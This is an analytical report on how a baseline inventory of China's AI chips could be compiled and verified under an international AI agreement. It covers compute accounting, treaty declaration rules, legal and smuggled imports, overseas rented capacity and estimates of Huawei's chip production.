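# Establishing a baseline inventory of China's AI chips

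## What a baseline declaration is and what it would list

A baseline declaration is a state's first list of the items an agreement covers, as they stand on an agreed date. Under an AI agreement, it would list AI chips, which are processors built to produce large AI models (training) or to run the finished models to answer requests (inference). Examples include the H100 from the US company Nvidia and the Ascend 910C from China's Huawei. Several proposals for limiting advanced AI focus on these chips because they are expensive, specialised and come from few suppliers. China's stock is uncertain because Chinese companies bought chips abroad before US export controls took effect, smugglers brought in more afterwards, and Huawei and other domestic firms now make their own.

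Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap China's stock of AI chips at 3 million H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the computing power of one Nvidia H100), and inspectors watched every chip factory and port from the first day. The inspectors would know what was added to the stock, but they could not tell whether China was under the cap, because the starting stock might already exceed it. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that about 2.8 million H100e of computing power is available to China, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

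Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that old chips still matter even as production grows quickly, because the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, not on their share of the world total. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year, so a hidden cluster may even become more useful with time. Chips do fail with age, which weakens this argument about chips hidden for a decade, but hardly affects it for the first few years.

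In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that if an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory onward, the search for existing chips has to succeed only once, at the start. They expect most existing chips to be declared, with detection reserved for those that stay hidden. But factory monitoring will never pick up a chip that the first list missed.

Inspectors would test such a list for correctness (everything on it exists and is as described) and completeness (everything that should be on it is). Suppose China declares 8,000 chips at a data centre in Guizhou. If inspectors find 7,900 there, or 8,000 of a different model, the declaration is incorrect. If a warehouse in another province holds 5,000 chips that are not on the list, the declaration is incomplete, and counting the chips in Guizhou will not reveal that. Those 5,000 chips are undeclared stock, whether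 somebody hid them or forgot to list them.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in speed that a count of chips is a poor measure of computing power. ChinaTalk converts each model to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number, and shorter numbers make arithmetic faster but less precise. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent (H100e) by the H100's 16-bit rate, 989 trillion operations per second, or by a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. US export rules use TPP, which is the rate in trillions of operations per second times the bit length (989 × 16 = 15,824). Their two definitions agree for chips that, like the H100, run about twice as fast when the bit length halves.

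ChinaTalk gives both unit counts and H100e totals for the main models in China, and dividing one by the other yields a conversion rate for each. Here are the rates applied to an invented stock of 10,000 chips:

| Chip | Number | H100e per chip | H100e in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2,000 | 0.315 | 630 |
| Nvidia H20 | 6,000 | 0.15 | 900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2,000 | 0.77 | 1,540 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 3,070 |

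The H20s make up 60% of the chips and 29% of the computing power. The figure for the 910C is somewhat uncertain, since ChinaTalk says it is an open question whether Chinese chips perform as their makers promise.

The H20's low score is also misleading, because it understates how well the chip runs finished AI models. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under a US limit on arithmetic speed and gave it unusually fast memory. When an AI model writes text, the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new word or part of a word, and it often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating. Fast memory therefore matters more than fast arithmetic for this work, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 at it. Under a cap written only in H100e, a state could replace each H100 with nearly seven H20s and have far more capacity for running AI models.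 A declaration therefore ought to list the quantity of each chip model, so that anyone can redo the conversion with a different measure, which would be impossible from a single total.

US export controls account for much of this variety. The controls of 7 October 2022 stopped sales to China of the A100 and other chips above set levels of arithmetic speed and network bandwidth. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculate about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchange data with other chips more slowly. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended sales of those two as well. Nvidia then sold the H20 until April 2025, when the US government stopped those sales too. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25% surcharge, according to Bloomberg's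 *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The formal rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, provides for case-by-case licences and limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to US customers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them. By then Beijing was also restricting H200 imports.

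### What the proposals would have states declare

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants a halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability. Their paper contains the full text of a draft treaty for that purpose, and Article V deals with existing chips. It applies to any "covered chip cluster", which is a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100e of computing power or more than 1,280 GB of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect their machines, or if they work together on a task over a network. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are outside the definition because they total exactly 16, but adding a third in the same building would bring all 24 chips under it.

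The memory clause matters a good deal for China. Measured by processing power alone, it takes 107 H20s to pass 16 H100e. But the original H20 has 96 GB of memory, so 14 of them pass 1,280 GB. The clause is meant to prevent illicit training spread over many small sites, but it also accounts for much of what the H100e measure misses about the H20.

Under Article V, each state has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities, and submit a register. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where these exist, and the connections between them. States update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move AI chips, within a country or across a border, must get approval from the treaty's technical body and give 14 days' notice, so that inspectors can watch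 the transfer. Without notice, a state could move the same chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors.

Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body has certified their destruction. Otherwise, a state could write off good chips as scrap and keep them. But this rule is hard to apply to past losses. Some of the A100s that Chinese firms bought in 2021 have surely burned out and been recycled without an inspector to certify their destruction. ChinaTalk's totals don't subtract such losses. Even an honest declaration would therefore fall somewhat short of cumulative sales, and the two sides would have to agree on what evidence of an old loss is sufficient.

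Sets of chips below 16 H100e may stay where they are, unlisted, as long as nobody pools them or rotates them among sites to escape monitoring. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold as a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person owns that many, while training a large model on so few takes impractically long. They concede that clusters this small will probably be hard to find. They also mention the alternative of declaring in stages, with sites above 100,000 H100e due in the first ten days, sites above 10,000 in the following thirty, and smaller ones later. This would suit inspectors who need time to build capacity, but it would also give a state longer to hide the small sites.

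Other proposals set a much higher threshold or none at all. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of them. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only four of the eight specify any threshold, and one of these, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, limits only the total number of operations in a training run (10<sup>25</sup>). A chip owner cannot work out from that figure what to declare. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would license computing clusters from 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second and prohibit them above 10<sup>19</sup>. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both thresholds ten times higher, at 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup>. At the H100's 16-bit rate, the two licensing thresholds correspond to about 100 and 1,000 H100e, compared with 16 in the MIRI draft. These thresholds are for licensing rather than declaration, but an authority that licenses clusters needs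 a list of them.

A company with 80 servers of eight H20s each would have 640 chips, or about 96 H100e. It would have to register under the MIRI draft but would fall far below Aguirre's threshold. Whether it reaches the threshold in *A Narrow Path*, 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, depends on the bit length of the operations. The company falls just short at 16 bits, but has nearly double the threshold at 8 bits, where the chips run twice as fast. A treaty that states its threshold in operations per second therefore has to specify the bit length too.

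### Choices that change the total

Two honest declarations of the same country's chips could give quite different totals, partly because of the date each one uses. Article V sets a deadline for the register but no single date for all its entries. If one site counts its chips on day 30 and another on day 90, a shipment between them can appear twice or not at all. The date also affects which imports are included. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, licensed H200s first reached China in August 2026, and by November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. A list dated 1 July would include none of those. If the parties announce a date in advance, a state can also use the interval to hide chips.

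The quantity of chips in storage is larger. AsiaOne, drawing on Reuters, reports that around 600,000 H200s are stored in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, so this is some 600,000 H100e, about a third of the total that ChinaTalk estimated to be inside China. A declaration limited to chips in operation would omit all of them, as would one limited to the mainland. The MIRI draft would cover them even though they are not in operation, because chips stored in the same warehouse form a covered cluster, as do the spares that data centres keep. The parties would still have to define "China" to establish whether chips in Hong Kong count. US export controls include Hong Kong in China but list Macau separately.

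The unit a declaration uses to count hardware matters a great deal because systems differ widely in computing power. A server with eight H20s amounts to 1.2 H100e, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs, amounts to nearly 300. A count of systems would list each as one item. Servers are also poor units for inspection because technicians can swap the chips without changing the label on the case. Scher and colleagues ask for identifiers of the chips themselves, which seems right, though it means opening a great many machines or trusting what their software reports.

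A die is the piece of silicon cut from a wafer. It becomes a chip only when a factory packages it, alone or with other dies, and for most leading AI chips also with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A bare die cannot run anything, but it can become a working chip fairly soon if the memory is available. The production monitoring in the MIRI draft starts with fabrication, the step that makes the die, and also covers packaging. It would therefore detect a die made before the treaty and packaged afterwards at a monitored plant, but both the baseline and the monitoring would miss a die that went to an unknown plant. Listing dies and unused memory stacks separately, without converting them into H100e, would close this gap without adding chips that do not yet exist to the total.

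Gaming cards can run AI models too, and China has many of them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics processors out of their analysis and leave open whether such chips could be used to break an agreement. Scher and colleagues don't separate AI chips from other fast processors, because they see no clear line between them. They would count hardware if someone could set it up to train or run AI and the set exceeds the threshold. Under the MIRI draft, a hall with several hundred gaming cards would go on the list, but it would stay off if the treaty named only data-centre models. A teenager's computer would stay off under either rule. The broader rule is safer, but officials would also have to check internet cafés and animation studios, so their count would be less exact.

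Armed forces and intelligence services will want to keep their holdings secret, but Article V covers all clusters within a state's jurisdiction and makes no exception for them. A government could use an exception to hide chips it preferred not to declare. Even if no government did, the total would be unreliable, because the other side could not know how many chips were exempt. States could still keep military computing secret from the public by declaring it to each other in a confidential annex. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union similarly exchanged the coordinates of their nuclear sites under a classified agreement attached to the START I treaty of 1991.

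### Chips outside China

Chinese companies also use AI chips in other countries, owning some and renting many. James reported that each approved company could buy up to 100,000 H200s under its US licence, but that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. US policy still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants chips for a site in a third country. Hong Kong is outside the mainland but does not count as a third country, so these H200s may well overlap with the 600,000 chips in storage.

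ChinaTalk's median estimate for the rented chips that China can use remotely is about 1.0 million H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is larger than its separate estimates for legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production. The author assigned a range to each known project, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance (TikTok's owner) uses with the US company Oracle, and Tencent and Alibaba sites elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The author then added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, and a multiplier for undiscovered projects. A computer drew random values from these ranges many times. The multiplier is necessarily a guess, and the four big American cloud companies would not disclose how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers, so the estimate is best read as an order of magnitude.

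The delay in sending signals over long distances seems unlikely to stop Chinese developers from using this pool for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts they can for that reason. The heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same building, and a developer in Beijing only needs to send in the data and collect the result.

Chips that Chinese companies own or rent abroad could be declared by location, owner or user. Under the MIRI draft, each state declares the chips within its jurisdiction, so Malaysia would declare the cluster in Johor. That works if nearly every country joins, but in a treaty between only the United States and China, the cluster would appear on neither list. Declaration by owner would put Chinese-owned chips abroad on China's list, though inspectors would need the host country's permission to see them. Declaration by user is the least practical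 of the three, because a rented chip can serve a Chinese firm one day and a Brazilian firm the next. A reasonable compromise would be for China to list the chips its companies own abroad, site by site, and report rented capacity as a separate figure that is not counted in its total stock.

Until recently, few official records would have been available to support the figure for rented computing power. The US government took the view in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing time over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. This changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) began requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it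 will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12 million, about 758 H100e, and explains that operators must add up data centres that function as one. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Centres that already served Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

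ChinaTalk made its estimate before the rule, and the rented total could shrink quickly if the bureau refuses many licences. The applications should at least show Washington who rents what. But smaller rentals need no licence, and neither do commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show their users. ByteDance runs one of the largest such systems in the world, and its cluster in Johor was the biggest variable in ChinaTalk's calculation.

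## Chips imported legally and stockpiled before controls

The easiest chips to count in China are those that Nvidia and its US rival AMD sold there legally. Both companies publish their revenue every quarter, so outsiders can estimate how many chips they sold. ChinaTalk puts the total at just over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. The top of that range is about 1.4 times the bottom, compared with seven times for smuggled chips.

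| Chip | Period of lawful sale | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | June 2020 to October 2022 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| AMD MI250X | until October 2022 | 3,000 | 582 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| Nvidia H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,423 | 116,423 |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
| AMD MI308X | about the same as the H20 | 32,500 | 21,523 |
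| Total | | 1,966,141 | 462,724 |

All of these are estimates, and the last few digits of each mean nothing.

### Buying between the controls

Chinese firms bought only about 14% of this computing power before the first controls in October 2022. Another 82% comes from the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed to take advantage of gaps in the US rules. In the one year when the A800 and H800 were legal, Chinese customers bought about 155,000 H100e of these two chips, about two and a half times the computing power they had bought in A100s.

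The H20 went on sale a few months after the second round of controls, and its buyers had plenty of warning that sales might be stopped. Many US officials argued for banning the chip during 2024, but the Biden administration ran out of time, according to *EMERGENCY POD*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode on the chip. The Trump administration stopped the sales in April 2025 with "is-informed" letters, which directly tell a company to stop selling a product and are faster than writing a rule.

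H20 sales sped up before the letters arrived. The research group Epoch AI reports that Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in spring 2025. At Epoch AI's average price for that year, about $11,400, that is about 400,000 chips in one quarter, or 135,000 a month. Analysts estimated sales of about a million for 2024, or roughly 90,000 a month from the February launch. Stockpiling probably explains part of the increase, but demand for AI chips was also growing quickly, and sales figures don't show how much each contributed.

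### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia does not publish how many H20s or A800s it sold. ChinaTalk took its Nvidia figures from Epoch AI. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from data-centre computing hardware, estimates each model's share of it, mostly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides by an average price gathered from press reports and analysts. For the first quarter of 2023, Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* attributes $351 million of revenue to the A800. At $12,000 each, that is 29,250 chips, with a range of 22,439 to 38,054.

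This calculation depends heavily on the price. Epoch AI puts the H20's 2024 price between $10,000 and $15,000, so revenue of $12 billion could mean anywhere from 800,000 to 1.2 million chips. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, and the revenue from those sales includes other parts.

Nvidia's sales figures provide one check on Epoch AI's model. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of its successor, Blackwell. The model's estimates were fairly close, at 4.3 million for Hopper (about 8% too high) and 2.54 million for Blackwell (15% too low). But Huang's figures excluded China, so they do not test the model's counts of the H800 or the H20.

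The A100 estimate is the least reliable of those for Nvidia chips. Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market but sold the same A100 worldwide, so analysts have to guess what share went to China. ChinaTalk attributes most of the width of its range to this guess. The total may also omit the A100s that Chinese firms bought in 2020 and 2021, because Nvidia began shipping the chip in June 2020 and Epoch AI's data begin in 2022. ChinaTalk presents its figure as covering the whole period of lawful sale, but those purchases are missing unless it filled the gap in some other way.

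ChinaTalk's conversion rate for the MI308X looks wrong. It is 0.66 H100e per chip, but the US rule of October 2023 required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which is about 0.30 H100e. AMD could hardly have sold a chip twice that fast without a licence. At 0.30 H100e each, the 32,500 chips would equal less than 10,000 H100e. This correction would lower the total by only about 12,000 H100e, well within the margin of error.

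The market research firm IDC's count is much higher. It estimates that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards in China and AMD 160,000, apparently in 2025 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. ChinaTalk counts 1.93 million Nvidia chips across all years, and about a fifth of IDC's number for AMD. IDC probably includes cheaper cards, whereas Epoch AI leaves out gaming cards and counts Nvidia's lower-grade data-centre chips, such as the L40, as zero. That would explain the gap for Nvidia better than the gap for AMD, which is more than 100,000 cards. Anyone using either figure to judge a declaration should first find out what those AMD cards are.

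### The H200 in 2026

ChinaTalk's total excludes the H200, which has been open to approved Chinese buyers since December 2025. According to the US think tank IFP, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. The January rule that made these sales possible also covers AMD's MI325X.

Nvidia shipped very few H200s to China in the first half of 2026. In January, Beijing allowed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to order about 400,000 of the chips, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. In March, Huang said that Nvidia had licences and purchase orders for many Chinese customers and was restarting production, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). Yet on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there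 had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Both governments had set conditions. Washington has approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. AsiaOne reports that Washington collects its 25% surcharge as a tariff when the chips, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, enter the United States on their way to China. This detour is useful for a baseline count because it should leave a type of customs record that does not exist for the older chips.

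Beijing's restrictions have held back more chips than Washington's. By August 2025, Chinese regulators had steered state-backed projects away from the H20, and many buyers had cancelled their contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*. In July 2026, officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should give priority to Chinese chips for running finished models. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). When the first deliveries arrived in August, The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reported that Beijing wanted the hardware kept in Hong Kong.

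On 11 November, Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since the December decision, which is the total four companies would have received at the reported 10,000 each. Six days later, Nvidia disclosed its $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter to October. If H200s cost $22,000 to $30,000 each, Epoch AI's range for Hopper chips in 2025, that revenue corresponds to 80,000 to 109,000 chips, at least twice Grunewald's estimate. The two figures need not conflict, because Nvidia's revenue covers chips sold regardless of destination, while Grunewald counted only those that entered the mainland.

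The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong are harder to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Even at $22,000 each, they would be worth about $13 billion, more than five times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter, and Kessler's testimony suggests that large exports before then were unlikely. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the chips and not yet have recorded a sale, or the figure, which Reuters got from two unnamed people, may be too high. A declaration would have to establish who owns these chips as well as how many there are.

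*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter includes no data-centre revenue from China. Adding Grunewald's 40,000 to ChinaTalk's total gives about 500,000 H100e of legally imported chips on the mainland. If Beijing let in all the chips reported to be in Hong Kong, the figure would rise to 1.1 million without any new sales.

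Chinese firms are also buying a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500, which complies with the export rules without any special arrangement. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If the card's performance is just under the 2023 limit of about 0.30 H100e, 3 million would add about 900,000 H100e, nearly twice all the lawful imports so far. The card may be slower than that, and the orders may not all be delivered, as happened with the H200. A declaration that covered only Nvidia's flagship data-centre chips would omit these cards.

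### What the sales figures leave out

Sales figures are a much better guide to how many chips entered China than to who has them now. Nvidia often does not sell to the final user, because most of its chips go to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers and sell those on. Exporters needed no US licence for the A100, A800, H800 or H20 while those chips were legal to export, so the US government never collected a list of their end users. For the H200, however, it approved each buyer by name.

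Owners inside China can also resell their chips. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s was on offer in the mainland for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. Such prices give companies with spare chips a strong incentive to sell. Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings, and those servers were banned models, but a lawfully imported H800 can change owners in the same way. Someone who started from Nvidia's customer list would be unlikely to find owners like the drone distributor.

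The high prices are also indirect evidence that few working chips sit idle on the mainland, at least among private firms that are free to sell. State-backed owners may be slower to sell. The H200s in Hong Kong are idle only because they lack Beijing's permission.

Some of the older chips no longer work. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia data-centre chip between three and six years, and the Chinese total as of December 2026 depends heavily on which figure is used. If every chip lasted exactly three years, all the A100s, MI250Xs, A800s and H800s would have stopped working by then, and ChinaTalk's figure of 460,000 H100e would fall to about 245,000. If every chip lasted six years, only the A100s from the first few months of sales would have stopped working.

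The higher figure is probably closer to the truth. Owners often retire chips that may still run well, because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. American cloud companies can switch to the latest model whenever it pays, but Chinese companies mostly cannot, so they have more reason to repair an A100 from 2021 and keep it running, or to sell it to somebody who will.

A dishonest declaration could exploit the large allowance for honest losses. If China declared 120,000 A100s against estimated sales of about 198,000, the missing 78,000 might have failed, or they might be in an undeclared data center. The sales estimate might also be too high, because analysts could only roughly divide A100 sales between China and the rest of the world.

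## Chips made in China

Huawei does not publish its sales of Ascend chips, so outsiders cannot estimate the number of chips from revenue as they do with Nvidia. Most instead estimate how much silicon and memory Huawei had and subtract what its suppliers probably lost in production. These losses cause much of the uncertainty, because chip factories discard a large share of the chips they start making and rarely disclose the amount.

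### From wafer to server

An Ascend 910C begins on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Huawei designs the chip, and contract manufacturers print the circuits. SMIC, the leading contract manufacturer in China, now does most of the printing, but TSMC printed many of the earlier dies. Each of the 910C's dies measures 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on one wafer. The plant scraps some wafers during production. It keeps a history of every batch, and its purchases of blank wafers provide a rough check on how many wafers it started processing.

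Technicians then test each die with fine probes, map the ones that work and cut up the wafer. The share that works is the yield, and it falls quickly as dies get larger, because a big die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres had a yield of 70%, the same density of defects would leave 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies intact. By the same arithmetic, the yield would be about 18% for the 910C's dies and 35% for the roughly 400-square-millimetre dies of its successor, the Ascend 950. Each chip needs two dies, so one wafer would supply about seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. SMIC's real yields may be quite different.

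A defect does not always ruin a die. Chip designers almost always build in spare parts, and Nvidia can disconnect a faulty section by blowing tiny fuses, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The map of good dies therefore depends partly on the manufacturer's standard, and a die it rejected may still be usable.

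Chipmakers buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from other companies, which make it by stacking thin memory dies. These suppliers lose some stacks to bad layers or connections. Their invoices show how many stacks a chipmaker bought, and imported stacks should also appear in the exporting country's customs records.

A packaging plant mounts two processor dies and eight memory stacks on a shared base to make one 910C. When assembly fails, the plant usually loses all ten parts, including some that worked before. The plant's assembly log should show which batches of dies and memory went into each package.

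The finished chip then goes through a final test at full speed. The maker scraps chips that fail and sells slower ones as a lesser version, which may be why published ratings for the older Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. The test log records each chip's result, normally with its serial number.

Finally, a server maker mounts the chips on boards, loses a few more and keeps some as spares. The sales invoice for the server is the first record that shows who received the chip. Nobody outside China can see most of the earlier records, and whether inspectors could see them would depend on the agreement.

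### Which part runs out first

A surplus of one part cannot make up for a shortage of another. The number of working 910Cs that Huawei can make in a year is therefore

*chips = min(D × d ÷ 2, M × m ÷ 8, P) × p*

where *D* is the number of dies printed and *d* the share that work, *M* is the number of memory stacks and *m* the share that work, *P* is the number of chips the packaging plants can attempt, and *p* is the share of those that pass the final test.

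Grunewald forecasts about 7 million usable memory stacks and a packaging yield of 70% for 2026. That is enough stacks to attempt 875,000 chips, of which about 612,000 would work. Grunewald gets roughly 590,000, and the difference is probably due to rounding in the inputs. The table below adds two invented figures, 2 million good dies and packaging capacity for 1.2 million chips, then changes one input at a time.

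| Case | Good dies | Memory stacks | Packaging yield | Working chips | Runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald's inputs | 2 million | 7 million | 70% | 612,500 | Memory |
| Better packaging | 2 million | 7 million | 80% | 700,000 | Memory |
| More memory | 2 million | 10 million | 70% | 700,000 | Dies |
| Fewer dies | 1 million | 7 million | 70% | 350,000 | Dies |
| Less memory | 2 million | 2 million | 70% | 175,000 | Memory |

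The figure of 2 million stacks in the last row comes from Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about that many in 2026, and Huawei to have used up its foreign memory by then. They forecast a resulting output of 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. But 2 million stacks are enough for 250,000 only if packaging never fails, so their forecast looks too high given their assumptions.

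Dies are probably not the tightest limit. At the illustrative yield of 18%, SMIC would need about 10,000 wafers a month to supply all the dies for Grunewald's forecast. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, though phone chips and other firms' AI chips use some of that. According to Epoch AI, China is strong in packaging because foreign chip firms have sent this work to companies there for decades.

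The supply of Chinese HBM is growing so fast that estimates of annual output depend heavily on timing. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and will use nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026. The 2025 figure fits the company's filings for its stock market listing, in which ordinary memory accounts for about 99% of 2025 revenue. Multiplying 30,000 by twelve would badly overstate the supply for 2026. Epoch AI treats these figures as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip. Together, these adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

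### Dies from TSMC, memory from Samsung

Huawei relied largely on foreign parts in 2024 and 2025. It obtained more than two million Ascend dies from TSMC through shell companies, in violation of US export controls. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through one such company, Sophgo.

How many dies Huawei may have left depends on whether it got 2 million or 2.9 million from TSMC. The 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two, so the chips that SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 contain about 2 million dies. If 20% of packages failed, Huawei needed about 2.5 million. If TSMC supplied 2.9 million, Huawei could have made all those chips without SMIC and had 400,000 dies left over, plus any dies SMIC made. If TSMC supplied only 2 million, SMIC must have supplied at least 500,000.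 Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026.

The memory came mostly from Samsung. On 2 December 2024, the US government announced controls on HBM that required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, according to Patel and colleagues, and 11.4 million in all. They put the total from all suppliers at 13 million, which they consider enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. This again assumes that packaging never fails; at a yield of 80%, the figure would be 1.3 million.

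Epoch AI estimates how much of this memory Huawei still had at the start of 2026:

- Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
- From late 2024 through 2025, it made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. These chips contain about 6.1 million stacks.
- At a packaging yield of 80%, making them used up 7.6 million stacks.
- That left 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield.

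The packaging yield affects both how many stacks Huawei has used and how many chips the rest would make. If the yield were ten percentage points lower, at 70%, Huawei would have used 8.7 million stacks, and the remaining 1.7 million would make only 150,000 chips, almost halving the result. The 80% share is also an assumption, and it matters about as much.

Some HBM also reached China after the controls. Patel and colleagues describe a scheme in which suppliers shipped it attached to chips that did not work. They believe this route has closed since they exposed it. Epoch AI estimates the quantity from the financial accounts of two Samsung distributors that allegedly took part. It treats their unusually high revenue as proceeds from smuggling and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. By this method, the use of smuggled memory in 2025 saved enough stockpiled HBM for another 150,000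 910Cs, which raises the number Huawei could make from leftovers in 2026 to 430,000. Epoch AI calls the smuggling estimate highly speculative.

### Old parts and the baseline date

These stockpiles make it hard to say which chips existed on the baseline date. Suppose the date had been 1 January 2026, and China had honestly declared every finished chip. The list would not have included the 2.8 million stacks in Epoch AI's estimate, although they could become 280,000 910Cs (about 215,000 H100e) within months. China could argue that these chips were old stock it had not finished assembling, and the United States could reply that they were new production. Neither would be clearly wrong unless the agreement had already settled the question.

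Published production figures mix old and new parts. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* recounts a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across its models. But those projections included dies that Huawei already had in inventory, according to the version of the story republished by IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society. Adding the 1.6 million to an earlier count would therefore include some dies twice.

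A chip's markings may not show when or where its parts were made. Manufacturers usually print the assembly date on the package, so a 910C labelled 2026 can contain a TSMC die and Samsung memory from 2024. One teardown of a 910C found this combination of suppliers. Taking a chip apart generally destroys it, so inspectors could check only a small sample this way.

A separate list of dies and memory would at least record the parts, but a dishonest factory could still hide chips by overstating its packaging losses. The 2.8 million memory stacks are enough to attempt 350,000 chips. If the factory achieved a yield of 80% but reported 70%, it could declare 245,000 working chips and leave another 35,000 undeclared. Inspectors could ask to see the failed packages, but a factory can discard those quickly.

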